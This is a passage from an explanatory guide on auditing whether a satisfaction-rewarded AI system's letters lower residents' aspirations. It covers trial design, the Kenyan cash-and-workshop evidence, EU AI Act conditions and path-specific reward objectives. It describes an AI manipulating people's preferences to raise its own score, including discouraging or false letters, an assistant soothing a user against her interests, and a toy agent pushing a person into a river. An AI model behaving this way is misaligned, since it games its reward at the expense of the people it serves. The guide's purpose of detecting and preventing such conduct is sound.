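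The subtraction may also remove too much. If discouraging letters are usually longer and length affects how readers respond, subtracting everything that discouragement predicts also removes the average difference in length, so the analyst can no longer correct for it. The published test doesn't show how serious this problem is. Feldman and colleagues generated more than 600,000 texts but showed them to no readers. Instead, they simulated responses from the already adjusted summaries, with a true average effect of 5. The method reduced the error considerably under these favourable conditions.

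In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, Wibisono and Wang (2026) start with a whole university course description instead of a single feature. Exact paragraphs hardly ever recur, so they can't be compared directly. They argue that the comparison would be useless anyway, because no university wants the same paragraph for every course. An instructor wants to know which features attract students, but she can use only those she is free to change. For example, she can make the description of a statistics course more direct, but she can't change the subject to organic chemistry. The method therefore holds the content fixed and looks for the stylistic feature with the largest effect.

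This division suits the city well, because the content would be the facts about a resident's services and the style would be the framing. The feature can be a matter of degree. Suppose that four letters all state a nine-month wait. Raters score two of them 0.9 for discouragement and the other two 0.1, and the recipients' indexes average 48 and 52, respectively. Weighting each letter by its score gives an average of 48.4, and weighting it by one minus its score gives 51.6. The difference, −3.2 points, is the estimated effect of a shift toward discouragement.

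The overlap condition applies here too, so among letters with the same content, some need to score high and others low. Unless the city randomised the writing, the auditor also needs a record of everything that influenced both the letter and the resident's aspirations. The method searches many features for the most influential one, and a feature can look harmful by luck, so she should measure the chosen feature's effect using letters she kept out of the search.

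The assumption most likely to fail in the city is that other elements of style don't change along with the chosen feature. If the system's discouraging letters are also shorter and more formal than its plain letters about the same wait, the −3.2 points reflect the combined effect of all these differences, as Wibisono and Wang acknowledge. An official could still use that figure to choose between two ways of instructing the system, since the resulting letters would again differ in all these ways. To learn whether the discouraging phrases alone cause the harm, the auditor would have to go back to pairs of letters, have a person remove only those phrases, and assign the two versions at random.

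## Varying messages and services together

The message trial doesn't change anyone's services, so it can't show what the city would gain by shortening the queue. A separate trial could measure that by assigning shorter waits by lottery while the AI system continued to write all the letters. In the invented city, going back to the old message rule would raise the index from 50 to 56, and going back to the old services would raise it from 50 to 57.

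An official who had both results might add the gains and expect an index of 63 if the city made both changes. The index would be 60, because each improvement is worth less once the other is in place. Neither trial can reveal this mistake, because nobody in either trial gets both improvements. A *factorial trial* assigns messages and services at random, independently of each other, so it produces all four combinations and can show how the two improvements work together.

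A lottery for waits lets the auditor measure the interaction between the letter and the wait. It would be easier to compare the letter's effect on people with long and short waits within the message trial, but the system chose who waits. If the letter does more harm to people with long waits, the reason may be job losses in their neighbourhoods rather than the wait.

The message trial is enough if the city has already decided which services to provide and only has to choose a letter. A factorial trial is worth its much higher cost when the city has to decide whether to spend money on services, letters or both.

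### Services a city can draw lots for

Randomising services needs a stronger justification than randomising letters, because people lose more by missing a training place than by getting a worse letter. Scarcity can justify it. If 400 people have an equal claim to 200 places, half of them will go without however the city allocates the places, and a lottery is arguably fairer than favouring the people who call the office most often. In 2008 the state of Oregon drew names from a waiting list of about 90,000 people for a limited number of places in its public health insurance, and economists used the draw to study the effects of insurance. Anyone with a legal entitlement or an urgent need should get the service outside the lottery, and the city shouldn't hold back places it could fund to create a comparison group.

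A *phased roll-out* suits services that everyone will get, but not all at once. Mexico's Progresa programme, which paid cash grants to poor families, started in 320 randomly chosen villages in the late 1990s and reached 186 others later. The comparison ends when the last group joins, so it can't measure effects that take longer to appear. People who know they will get the service later may also want more before it arrives, much as the promise of cash changed behaviour in the Ugandan trial by Adhvaryu and colleagues. That would make the service look less effective than it is.

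For the electrician's course, suppose the college has room for half the applicants in two months and the other half in eleven. The auditor first draws lots for the start dates. Then, separately among the people with each date, she draws lots for the message rule. She follows this order because messages under both rules must describe each person's actual wait. The other precautions from the message trial still apply. Because residents know about the lottery, the service effect in the trial may be smaller than that of an ordinary cut.

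### Cash and a workshop in 415 Kenyan villages

*Aspiring to a Better Future* (Orkin, Garlick and colleagues, 2023) describes a factorial trial that measured aspirations directly. The researchers randomly assigned 415 villages in rural western Kenya to four groups and surveyed 8,309 women from poor households in those villages. The charity GiveDirectly offered the households cash in two of the groups. The researchers offered the women a workshop on raising their aspirations in one group with cash and one without, and a placebo workshop in the other two.

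The cash was worth $2,237 after adjusting for local prices, or about 59% of what an average household in the study consumed in a year. It arrived by mobile phone in three monthly payments. The aspirations workshop took about 80 minutes. Women watched two short films about fictional local women who had worked their way out of poverty, then drew their own best possible future, chose a goal, planned a first step for the coming week and discussed possible obstacles.

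The placebo workshop gave the same facts without the stories. In the aspirations film, a woman called Josefine says her chicken business failed five times, once because she overfed the hens and they didn't lay. Orkin and colleagues describe a placebo film in which a narrator only mentions that overfed chickens may not lay eggs. At the final survey, women from both workshops remembered a fact about the returns to schooling equally well and had similar beliefs about what extra farm work or a university degree would bring in. The difference in the workshops' effects therefore probably came from the stories and exercises, not from information.

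The placebo script includes an instruction to ask each woman to describe her future and to note her goals. This looks like a passage copied by mistake from the treatment script, but if staff followed it, the placebo group got a little of the treatment and the trial understates the workshop's effect.

Seventeen months after the workshops, the researchers reached 87% of the women and asked what income, assets and schooling for their child they wanted. The table shows the average of these aspirations, in standard deviations, relative to women who had the placebo workshop and no cash.

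| | Placebo workshop | Aspirations workshop |
|---|---|---|
| **No cash** | 0 | 0.092 |
| **Cash** | 0.130 | 0.178 |

On a city index with a standard deviation of 20, the working paper's estimates would equal 1.8 points for the workshop, 2.6 for the cash and 3.6 for both together. The peer-reviewed article, *Aspiring to a better future* (Orkin, Garlick and colleagues, 2025), also reports that the workshop and the cash each raised aspirations.

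Without cash, the workshop raised aspirations by 0.092. With cash, it raised them by 0.178 − 0.130 = 0.048. It therefore accounts for 52% of the joint rise if an analyst adds the workshop first and 27% if she adds it last. The interaction is

0.178 − 0.092 − 0.130 = −0.044.

The estimate is negative, like the invented city's −3, meaning that the second improvement adds less than it would have added alone. But Orkin and colleagues couldn't distinguish the estimate from zero (p = 0.398).

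That doesn't establish that the two effects simply add up. Working back from the p-value gives a 95% interval for the interaction of about −0.15 to +0.06. The trial therefore can't rule out an interaction of −0.092, which would mean that the workshop did nothing for women who had cash, or one of +0.06, which would mean that cash increased the workshop's effect by more than half.

### Did the cash make the workshop redundant?

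Orkin and colleagues suggest that cash largely substituted for the workshop, because cash raises aspirations by itself and the workshop then adds less. Their evidence on aspirations is weak. The workshop had a statistically significant effect without cash but not with it, and the difference between those two effects isn't significant.

The evidence on expectations is somewhat stronger. The workshop alone raised them by 0.091 and cash alone by 0.178, but the two together raised them by only 0.134. The interaction of −0.135 has a p-value of 0.019, or 0.180 after adjusting for the number of psychological outcomes tested. The clearest sign that the workshop and cash interfered with each other is in days worked. Each alone led households to work about 27 more days a year, but the two together led them to work only 9 more (p = 0.007, or 0.046 after adjustment).

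Readers of such results need to check whether the number for the combined group is an interaction or a joint effect. Orkin and colleagues planned a regression in which the term for women with both treatments would be the interaction, but they reported one in which it is the joint effect. Although the two regressions contain the same information, a reader who took 0.178 for an interaction would think that cash made the workshop far more effective, when the estimated interaction is slightly negative.

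The Kenyan results also illustrate why comparing subgroups is a poor substitute for randomising the service. Garlick, Walker and Orkin (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Effects of Poverty-Alleviating Interventions*, reanalysed the experiment and found no evidence that the effects differed with women's economic, psychological or demographic characteristics. An analyst with data only from the villages without cash would have seen the workshop help poorer and less poor women alike, and might have concluded that money doesn't change its effect. Yet when the researchers combined the workshop with a sudden cash transfer, a summary index of work, spending and wealth rose by 0.26 standard deviations, less than the 0.34 obtained by adding the separate effects of the cash (0.23) and the workshop (0.11). The interaction on that index isn't significant either (p = 0.166), so the results suggest that subgroup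 comparisons can mislead but don't prove it.

A workshop may add little to the effect of cash on one outcome but more to its effect on another. In *Cash Transfers and Role Models*, a four-arm experiment with 3,000 rural Kenyan women, Mahmud, Riley and Orkin (2025) found that combining cash with an aspirations workshop gave women a larger share of household resources than cash alone. The combination also reduced violence by their partners. So if a city finds that its letters have no effect on the aspirations of well-served residents, the letters may still affect those residents in other ways.

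These experiments raised aspirations, and aspirations may not fall by the same process. The workshop was a long meeting with films and exercises, and participants took home a wall calendar to remind them of their goals, whereas an AI administrator sends short routine messages, possibly for years. The cash was an unexpected gain, but the city's residents lost something they had been used to. Much of the rise in the aspirations index came from women's aspirations for a child's schooling, and the rises in desired income and assets were estimated too imprecisely to be statistically significant separately.

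In the Ethiopian safety-net trial, *Aspiring to more* (2024), a short film had no significant effect, perhaps because it was too slight or because the safety-net support had already raised people's aspirations. Orkin and colleagues offer a similar explanation for weak results from training courses for microfinance clients. The Ethiopian trial can't separate the two explanations because everyone in it received the support.

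### How many people an interaction takes

The message trial needs about 700 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 3 points when aspirations have a standard deviation of 20. An interaction of the same size takes more people because it combines four averages, each with its own random error. The number needed in each of the four cells is

n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation and δ is now the interaction. For 3 points this gives about 1,400 people per cell, or 5,600 in all, four times the total for the two-group trial.

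| What the auditor wants to detect, at 3 points | People per cell | People in all four cells |
|---|---|---|
| Message effect averaged over both service levels | 350 | 1,400 |
| Message effect at one service level | 700 | 2,800 |
| Interaction | 1,400 | 5,600 |

The first row shows the advantage of a factorial trial, which uses every participant to estimate both the average message effect and the average service effect. But in the invented city that average message effect is −4.5 points, and an official who plans to keep the new services needs the message effect under those services, which is −6 points.

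Interactions are often smaller than the effects they modify, so detecting them takes larger samples. Halving the interaction from 3 points to 1.5 quadruples the required sample to more than 22,000 people. The Kenyan trial, with about 7,200 women at the final survey, had roughly an 80% chance of detecting an interaction equal to 3 points on the city's index. To detect one as small as its own estimate of −0.044 standard deviations, it would have needed about 16,000 women per cell, even if the researchers had assigned individuals instead of villages.

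Auditors sometimes save money by testing for an interaction and, if they find none, estimating a single message effect for everyone. In Kenya, this approach would have put the workshop's effect at about 0.07. That is a fair average across villages with and without cash, but it may not describe either group. Reporting all four cells and an interval for the interaction is safer, even if the interval is very wide.

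If the auditor has to assign letters by area because neighbours compare them, she should still draw lots for places among individuals within each area. She can then measure the effect of a place within each area and check whether it differs between areas with the usual letter and areas with the plain one. Whatever neighbours have in common cancels out of the comparison within areas, so about 1,400 people per cell are enough again, unless the effect of a place varies a lot between areas. Assigning both letters and places by area would take about 4,830 people per cell, or 97 areas, with 50 people in each area and an intraclass correlation of 0.05. The precision of the estimate of the letter's own effect still depends mainly on the number of areas, and drawing lots among individuals does not improve it.

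### Telling people different odds, truthfully

Someone who wins a training place gets the teaching and also knows that she will get it. Either the teaching or the knowledge could raise her aspirations. To separate their effects directly, the city would have to lie to some winners by telling them they had lost.

In *Accounting for Behavior in Treatment Effects*, Chassang, Snowberg and colleagues (2015) proposed a way around this problem for medical trials. In their *two-by-two blind trial*, researchers randomly split patients into two groups. They tell patients in one group that they each have a 30% chance of getting the drug, tell those in the other that they each have a 70% chance, and then draw lots at those rates. Patients know their true odds without knowing whether they received the drug or a placebo.

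Comparing real and dummy pills within one group shows what the drug does when beliefs are the same. Comparing the groups among people with the same kind of pill shows what a stronger belief does, both with the drug and without it. If the belief has a larger effect on people taking the drug, the two interact. That could happen if confident patients exercise more and the drug works better in people who exercise. An ordinary blind trial, in which everyone has the same odds of getting the drug, can't measure this extra benefit.

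Chassang and colleagues looked for such interactions in six existing trials of antidepressants, three of paroxetine and three of imipramine. Half the trials had given patients a more than 65% chance of getting the drug. The odds affected whether patients dropped out. There was also an interaction that made paroxetine, but not imipramine, more effective. However, patients hadn't been randomly assigned to trials, so differences between the trials' doctors or patients could have produced the same pattern. The proposed design would remove that weakness by randomising the odds.

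Suppose 2,000 people in the invented city qualify for 1,000 training places. The city randomly assigns half of them to a group with a 30% chance of a place and half to a group with a 70% chance, so everyone has the same one-in-two chance before the draw. It tells each person their odds, how many places there are, and that a draw set the odds. If it didn't mention the draw, people in the 30% group might conclude that the city thinks little of them.

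Until the results come out, the two groups differ only in their odds. If the index averages 52 in the 30% group and 54 in the 70% group, better prospects raised aspirations by 2 points before anyone had attended a class. This helps the auditor interpret the message trial. If her belief questions show that the AI system's letters make people with a 70% chance think they have a 30% chance, 2 points is a reasonable estimate of the harm from that mistake, and she has found it without misleading anyone.

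The blinding ends with the announcement, because nobody can attend a course without noticing. A survey a year later could still show whether the earlier odds had left a mark. It might give these averages:

| | Told 30% | Told 70% |
|---|---|---|
| **Got a place** | 57 | 59 |
| **No place** | 51 | 50 |

Better odds raised aspirations by 2 points among the winners but lowered them by 1 point among the losers, who had more reason to feel let down. The auditor would miss this difference if she compared only the whole groups' averages, which are 52.8 and 56.3. Most of that 3.5-point gap exists because more people in the 70% group got places.

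The gaps between winners and losers, 6 points in one group and 9 in the other, still combine the effect of the teaching with the effect of knowing they won or lost. So for a course, the design can isolate the effect of a belief but not the effect of the service. It could isolate both for a service that residents don't see, such as extra hours a caseworker spends looking for vacancies for them. Even then, moving the odds from 30% to 70% changes beliefs by only 40 percentage points. If the effect of the belief is proportional to the odds, detecting it takes about six times as many people as detecting the effect of moving from no chance to certainty.

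### When farmers knew which seed they had

*Behavioral Responses and the Impact of New Agricultural Technologies* (Bulte, Beekman and colleagues, 2014) describes two trials in Tanzania that tested the effect of farmers knowing which seed they had received. Each trial randomly gave farmers a modern or a traditional variety of cowpea seed. Farmers knew which variety they had in the open trial but not in the double-blind trial.

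The modern seed did better in the open trial, but the two varieties did equally well in the blind one. Farmers who knew they had modern seed harvested about as much as farmers who didn't know which seed they had, while those who knew they had traditional seed harvested much less. Bulte and colleagues concluded that farmers' behaviour explained the whole advantage of the modern seed in the open trial. If so, knowing they had traditional seed discouraged farmers enough to reduce their harvests, much as a letter about poor prospects might reduce the effort someone puts into a course.

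A World Bank blog post later challenged this reading by counting farmers who had harvested nothing as having a harvest of zero. With those farmers included, the apparent effect of knowing that one had traditional seed disappeared.

For example, suppose 80 of 100 farmers who know they have traditional seed bring in a harvest, averaging 7.5 kilos, and 60 of 100 who don't know bring in one averaging 10 kilos. Among farmers with a harvest, those who know harvest less on average, but both groups average 6 kilos per farmer who received seed.

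The blog's calculation is more convincing, unless some of the missing harvests happened but weren't recorded. The lottery made the groups of farmers who received seed comparable, but not those in each group who harvested something, for the same reason that applicants who received one kind of letter aren't comparable with applicants who received another.

A survey of aspirations can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the city asks which qualification people want, but asks only those who say they want more training. If a letter made hesitant residents give up on training, they would drop out of the average, and aspirations would seem to rise. The survey should ask everyone and record a person who wants no further training as aspiring to the qualification they already have.

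## Judging the result and changing what the system is rewarded for

An auditor who has measured a message effect or a service effect still has to work out what that effect implies about the AI system and the score used to reward it.

### What each finding supports

Suppose two employers withdraw from the electrician's course and the wait grows to eleven months. Aspirations then fall by the same amount whether residents read the system's usual letter or a plain one with the same facts. The fall is a service effect, so rewriting the letters wouldn't reverse it. The auditor can report that the wording did no detectable harm. To call the cut unavoidable, she needs evidence that surveys can't provide, such as the employers' notices and a list of what else the system spent the training budget on.

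If services and facts are the same in both groups and the usual letter still lowers the index by 3 points, the wording is responsible, and the city can change it at once. The result doesn't show why the system writes that way. It may have picked up discouraging phrases from old official letters before anyone scored it on satisfaction. To test whether the satisfaction score causes the wording, engineers could train a second copy without the score and compare the letters. They could also check the log to see whether discouraging instructions became more common after earlier ones had led to higher ratings.

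The city can identify false messages without running a trial. If a letter says the wait is eleven months and the college's register shows two, the city has to correct the letter even if aspirations didn't change, because someone may have turned down a place after reading it. The pattern of errors reveals more about the system than any single error. If 170 of 200 wrong waiting times are too long, random mistakes can't explain the imbalance, though an out-of-date database might.

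A large service effect with no message effect means that the letters didn't lower aspirations, but the system may still be responsible if it chose the service cuts itself. Long waits also lower aspirations, and lower aspirations may raise satisfaction whatever their cause. The auditor should compare the system's allocation with how the old staff would have spent the same budget. She should also check whether the longest waits went to people whose ratings hardly change when service gets worse, since rewarding the system for satisfaction encourages such cuts.

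### Can it be kind to lower an aspiration?

A tenant who wants a five-room flat from a city that owns none will be disappointed every year. If a letter persuaded him to want three rooms, he might be content with what he has. Even Fazelpour and Magnani (2025), who criticise AI's influence on aspirations, note in *Aspirational Affordances of AI* that mass media can make people feel pressure to pursue ideals that are unattainable or don't suit them.

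*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an invented case in which Alice, who has health problems, asks an AI assistant to help her eat well. The assistant has learned to maximise her later satisfaction, and soothing her worries satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. She carries on eating badly and ends up truly satisfied, although the Alice who asked for help might have been horrified. We can't use her later satisfaction to judge whether the assistant treated her well, because the assistant produced it.

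The flat the tenant wants doesn't exist, but most aspirations are only unlikely to succeed. A system whose score rises when people want less has an incentive to treat unlikely aspirations as hopeless. Its forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. A resident who reads that she will never qualify may not apply, and her record will then seem to confirm the forecast.

For these reasons the system shouldn't decide which hopes to lower. It can state that 35 of every 100 applicants get a place, and one resident may then give up while another may apply twice. Any advice to drop a plan should come from an adviser who gains nothing if the resident drops it. Keeping up false hopes would be no kinder, so the city has to accept that some aspirations will fall after an honest letter.

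### Harm from accurate and polite messages

Fazelpour and Magnani use the term *aspirational harm* for cases where AI output narrows or distorts the concepts, images and stories that people use to imagine possible futures. They distinguish it from *allocative harm*, an unfair distribution of resources or opportunities, and from *representational harm*, which includes demeaning or stereotyping a group.

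In the invented city, giving women fewer training places would be an allocative harm, and a chat reply that called women bad with tools would be a representational one. Suppose instead that the chat politely and accurately describes care courses to women and mentions the electrician's course only if they ask. The replies insult nobody and the places stay open to everyone, but women may stop thinking of the trade as something they could do. Fazelpour and Magnani give the example of AI images and stories that keep showing women, and not men, in nurturing roles. Such portrayals can narrow what women imagine for themselves even when they are statistically accurate and flattering.

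They also imagine a career-guidance system that encourages girls to enter science by showing them successful women, all of whom are resilient and thrive in male-dominated workplaces. The girls may aim higher, but at a single model of success. An aspiration index would capture only the rise in aspirations, so the auditor should also compare how many different occupations people name after each kind of letter.

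Fazelpour and Magnani support the idea of aspirational harm with argument and examples, but they didn't measure anyone's aspirations. In what they present as an informal test, not an audit, they asked an image generator to show Iranian schoolgirls in 2040. It added drones and holographic tablets but left the country's political norms unchanged. The concept gives a city good reason to run a message trial, but a fall in aspirations isn't enough to establish the harm, since people may also want less after learning something true and useful.

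They also point out that conversations with AI are mostly private, whereas anyone can see and criticise an advertisement. A city could reduce this difference by publishing its message rule and a sample of anonymised replies.

### What an audit report must state

Suppose the four averages in the invented city had come from a factorial trial with 1,400 people in each cell and a standard deviation of 20. The auditor's report would need at least these entries.

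| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Comparison | The AI system's message rule, in a named version, against the old staff's rule, among applicants for training, after twelve months |
| Message effect under the old services | −3.0 points (95% interval −4.5 to −1.5) |
| Message effect under the new services | −6.0 points (−7.5 to −4.5) |
| Interaction | −3.0 points (−5.1 to −0.9) |
| How the auditor held services fixed | The college reserved each place before the draw for letters, and 96% of people started on the reserved date under either message rule |
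| Assumptions | Neighbours didn't compare letters, people who skipped the survey were alike in both letter groups, and the letters' effect is the same when people don't know that a lottery set their wait |

The intervals matter most when the auditor finds no message effect, because with an interval from −4 to +4 the city still can't tell whether the messages raised aspirations, lowered them or made no difference. The auditor should also report whether the letters stated the same facts.

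### What the EU's ban would require

If the city is in the European Union, some findings bear on Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which bans certain manipulative uses of AI. According to *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the ban applies only if several conditions are all met. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. Under the provisional text reproduced in Algolia's *Article 5*, the distortion must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. The practice must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. This harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, according to the law firm Freshfields.

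The relevant findings are slanted framing and false messages, but a three-point fall in aspirations doesn't meet even the behavioural condition, because people can want less without having made a decision. A difference in take-up comes closer to meeting it, as in the earlier example where the usual letter led at least one resident in ten to turn down a place.

The auditor would still have no proof of a banned technique, impaired judgement or significant harm. Her questions about what readers believe would help show whether the letter left them less able to make an informed decision, and later earnings would help show how much they lost. A false letter fits the word "deceptive" more easily than a gloomy but accurate one. An experiment can't settle whether the technique was "purposefully manipulative" if the system learned its wording from ratings and nobody intended it to discourage people,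 because that is a legal question.

Accurate news of a cut is unlikely to meet these conditions, but the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* confirm that an AI system that decides who is entitled to essential public benefits falls into the act's high-risk category. According to the guidelines, the act's exemption for scientific research doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so an auditor who sends the system's letters to real residents can't rely on it. Such tests fall under a separate regime in the act, which requires participants' free and informed consent.

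The ban took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action. An auditor deciding how much distortion counts as material therefore had no enforcement decision to consult.

### Training without a reward for lower aspirations

The city can also change the score so that the system is not rewarded for lowering aspirations. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training a system only on the effects of its actions that occur through approved causal paths. The paper calls part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to define a reward for and easy to manipulate, and suggests political beliefs as an example. Aspirations fit this description, since nobody can specify how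 much each resident ought to want.

Suppose satisfaction equals attainment minus aspiration. Policy A funds more training places, which raises attainment by 2. Policy B cuts a few places, which lowers attainment by 1, and sends gloomy letters that lower aspirations by 6. The new score replaces residents' actual aspirations with the ones they would have had under neutral messages.

| Policy | Change in attainment | Change in aspirations | Ordinary score | Score with aspirations held |
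|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| B | −1 | −6 | −1 − (−6) = +5 | −1 |

The ordinary score favours B, although B leaves residents with less. The new score holds aspirations fixed, so B's letters add nothing to it and A scores higher. The ordinary score also penalises policies that encourage residents. If the better courses in policy A raised residents' aspirations by 3 points, A's ordinary score would drop to 2 − 3 = −1, while its new score would stay at +2.

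The causal split is the one that auditors use to separate effects, but here the variable held at its old value is aspirations instead of services. Write a for the system's action, ā for a default action, Z(ā) for the aspirations that would follow the default, and U for satisfaction. The score for action a is

U(a, Z(ā)) − U(ā, Z(ā)).

The default has to include services as well as messages. Suppose honest news of B's cuts would have lowered aspirations by 4 points by itself. If the city calculated neutral aspirations separately for each policy, assuming plain letters about that policy's own services, B would score −1 − (−4) = +3 and beat A again. The system could then raise its score by using cuts to make people give up. Farquhar and colleagues prevent this by blocking every path to the delicate variable, including paths through other parts of the world, such as services.

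They suggest three ways to set the default: simulate what would happen under a trusted policy, predict how the delicate variable usually develops, or freeze it at its current value. In every case, the value must not depend on the action the system is about to take, or the incentive returns.

In a toy example of such a system, a software agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. With ordinary training, the agent pushes the person into a river and gets a reward of 10. When the score holds the person's position fixed, the agent takes the long way round for a reward of 1. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the same agent takes the short path. A city system trained this way could similarly respond when a resident changes her mind about a trade, without being rewarded for changing her mind itself.

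### What the new score leaves undone

Removing the incentive to lower aspirations doesn't stop the system from lowering them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulation in which users became more interested in whatever topics a recommendation system showed them. Compared with ordinary training, all three defaults slowed the drift in users' tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy. But tastes still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. The method is safe only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove stability. In the city, a system that had copied discouraging phrases from old letters could keep using them even if it wasn't rewarded for it.

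The new score can hide harm. Suppose B's attainment fell only because discouraged residents stopped applying. If their aspirations had stayed at the neutral level, they would have kept applying, so the calculation gives B a score of 0 instead of −1. The score therefore neither rewards nor penalizes the system for discouraging residents.

The city also needs a causal model to estimate what residents would have wanted under the default. For one round of decisions, a group that gets the default services and plain letters can provide an average estimate. An experiment is not enough over several rounds, because today's services affect later satisfaction both directly and by changing aspirations, and the score has to count only the direct effect. Farquhar and colleagues note that a designer can calculate this in a simulation but otherwise has to make further assumptions. They add that deciding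 what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical choice.

### Which messages are neutral?

Carroll and colleagues raise a deeper problem with any such default. In their model, a person's preferences can change, including through an AI system's actions, and how the person judges events depends on the preferences they hold at the time. They define "natural" preferences as those that would have developed if the system had done nothing, and influence as any departure from them. They group the method of Farquhar and colleagues with approaches that judge a system by these natural preferences, and find two weaknesses in doing so.

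Natural preferences may leave room for improvement. If girls in a district rarely consider the trades, their neutral aspirations won't include the trades, and a system that broadened their aspirations would get no credit for it.

Judging by natural preferences can also lead a system to influence people badly. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike being one. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became. Freezing preferences at their starting values doesn't help Derek, and it can lock people into views they might have outgrown.

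Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One cautious objective accepts a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing, under every set of preferences they could come to have. In the simple case above, this rule accepts A and rejects B, because at any fixed level of aspiration A is worth +2 and B is worth −1. But when a person's possible preferences conflict more sharply, doing nothing may be the only option it accepts.

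It isn't clear what doing nothing would mean for a public administration, because somebody has to allocate places and answer letters. Under the new services in the invented city, residents average 56 if they get the old staff's letters and 53 if they get plain ones, so two reasonable candidates for "neutral" differ by 3 points. This difference doesn't affect the choice between A and B, because any fixed aspiration cancels out of the subtraction.

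The choice of default matters when aspirations determine how much a service is worth. Suppose the city can fund only one course for everyone. The electrician's course is worth 10 points to residents who want the trade and 1 point to those who don't. The cleaning course is worth 5 points to everybody. If 60 in 100 residents would want the trade after reading the old staff's letters, the electrician's course is worth 6.4 points on average, so the system funds it. If only 40 in 100 would want it after reading plain letters, it averages 4.6 points, so the system funds the cleaning course. The city can't determine from any causal model which letters to treat as neutral.

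### Limiting influence directly

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems will inevitably influence preferences, and propose limits on how they do it. Their workshop paper sketches a mathematical framework but doesn't test it on a system. The framework separates a system's actions from how it presents information, much like the split between services and messages, and assigns the presentation to designers and institutions. In the invented city, the system writes its own letters, so to follow the proposal the city would have to take the wording out of the system's control, or at least stop using satisfaction to reward it for the wording. The city could instead train the letter-writing part on whether readers understand the facts.

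One proposed limit caps how far preferences may move from where they would have been under a reference policy, both at each step and in total. A cap alone leaves the incentive in place. If the city allowed a shift of 2 points, a system rewarded for satisfaction would tend to lower aspirations by the full 2. Combining the cap with a path-specific objective would remove the reward for doing so and also limit accidental harm. But the cap limits movement in either direction, so it restricts encouragement as tightly as discouragement, and it also counts changes in aspirations from better services. The city would do better to cap only the fall caused by messages.

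Kanwal and Tran leave open the choice of reference policy, which might be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. They acknowledge that a comparison with no intervention isn't enough where people's existing preferences reflect harms such as discrimination or addiction.

They also propose that a system should not, on average, increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences. An auditor could check this with the belief questions from a message trial. But the rule compares people's beliefs only with what they believed before, so it can allow a misleading message. Suppose a resident expects her course to start in twelve months, but the true wait is nine. A gloomy letter that leaves her expecting ten months passes because it reduces her error from three months to one, even though a plain letter would have told her nine.
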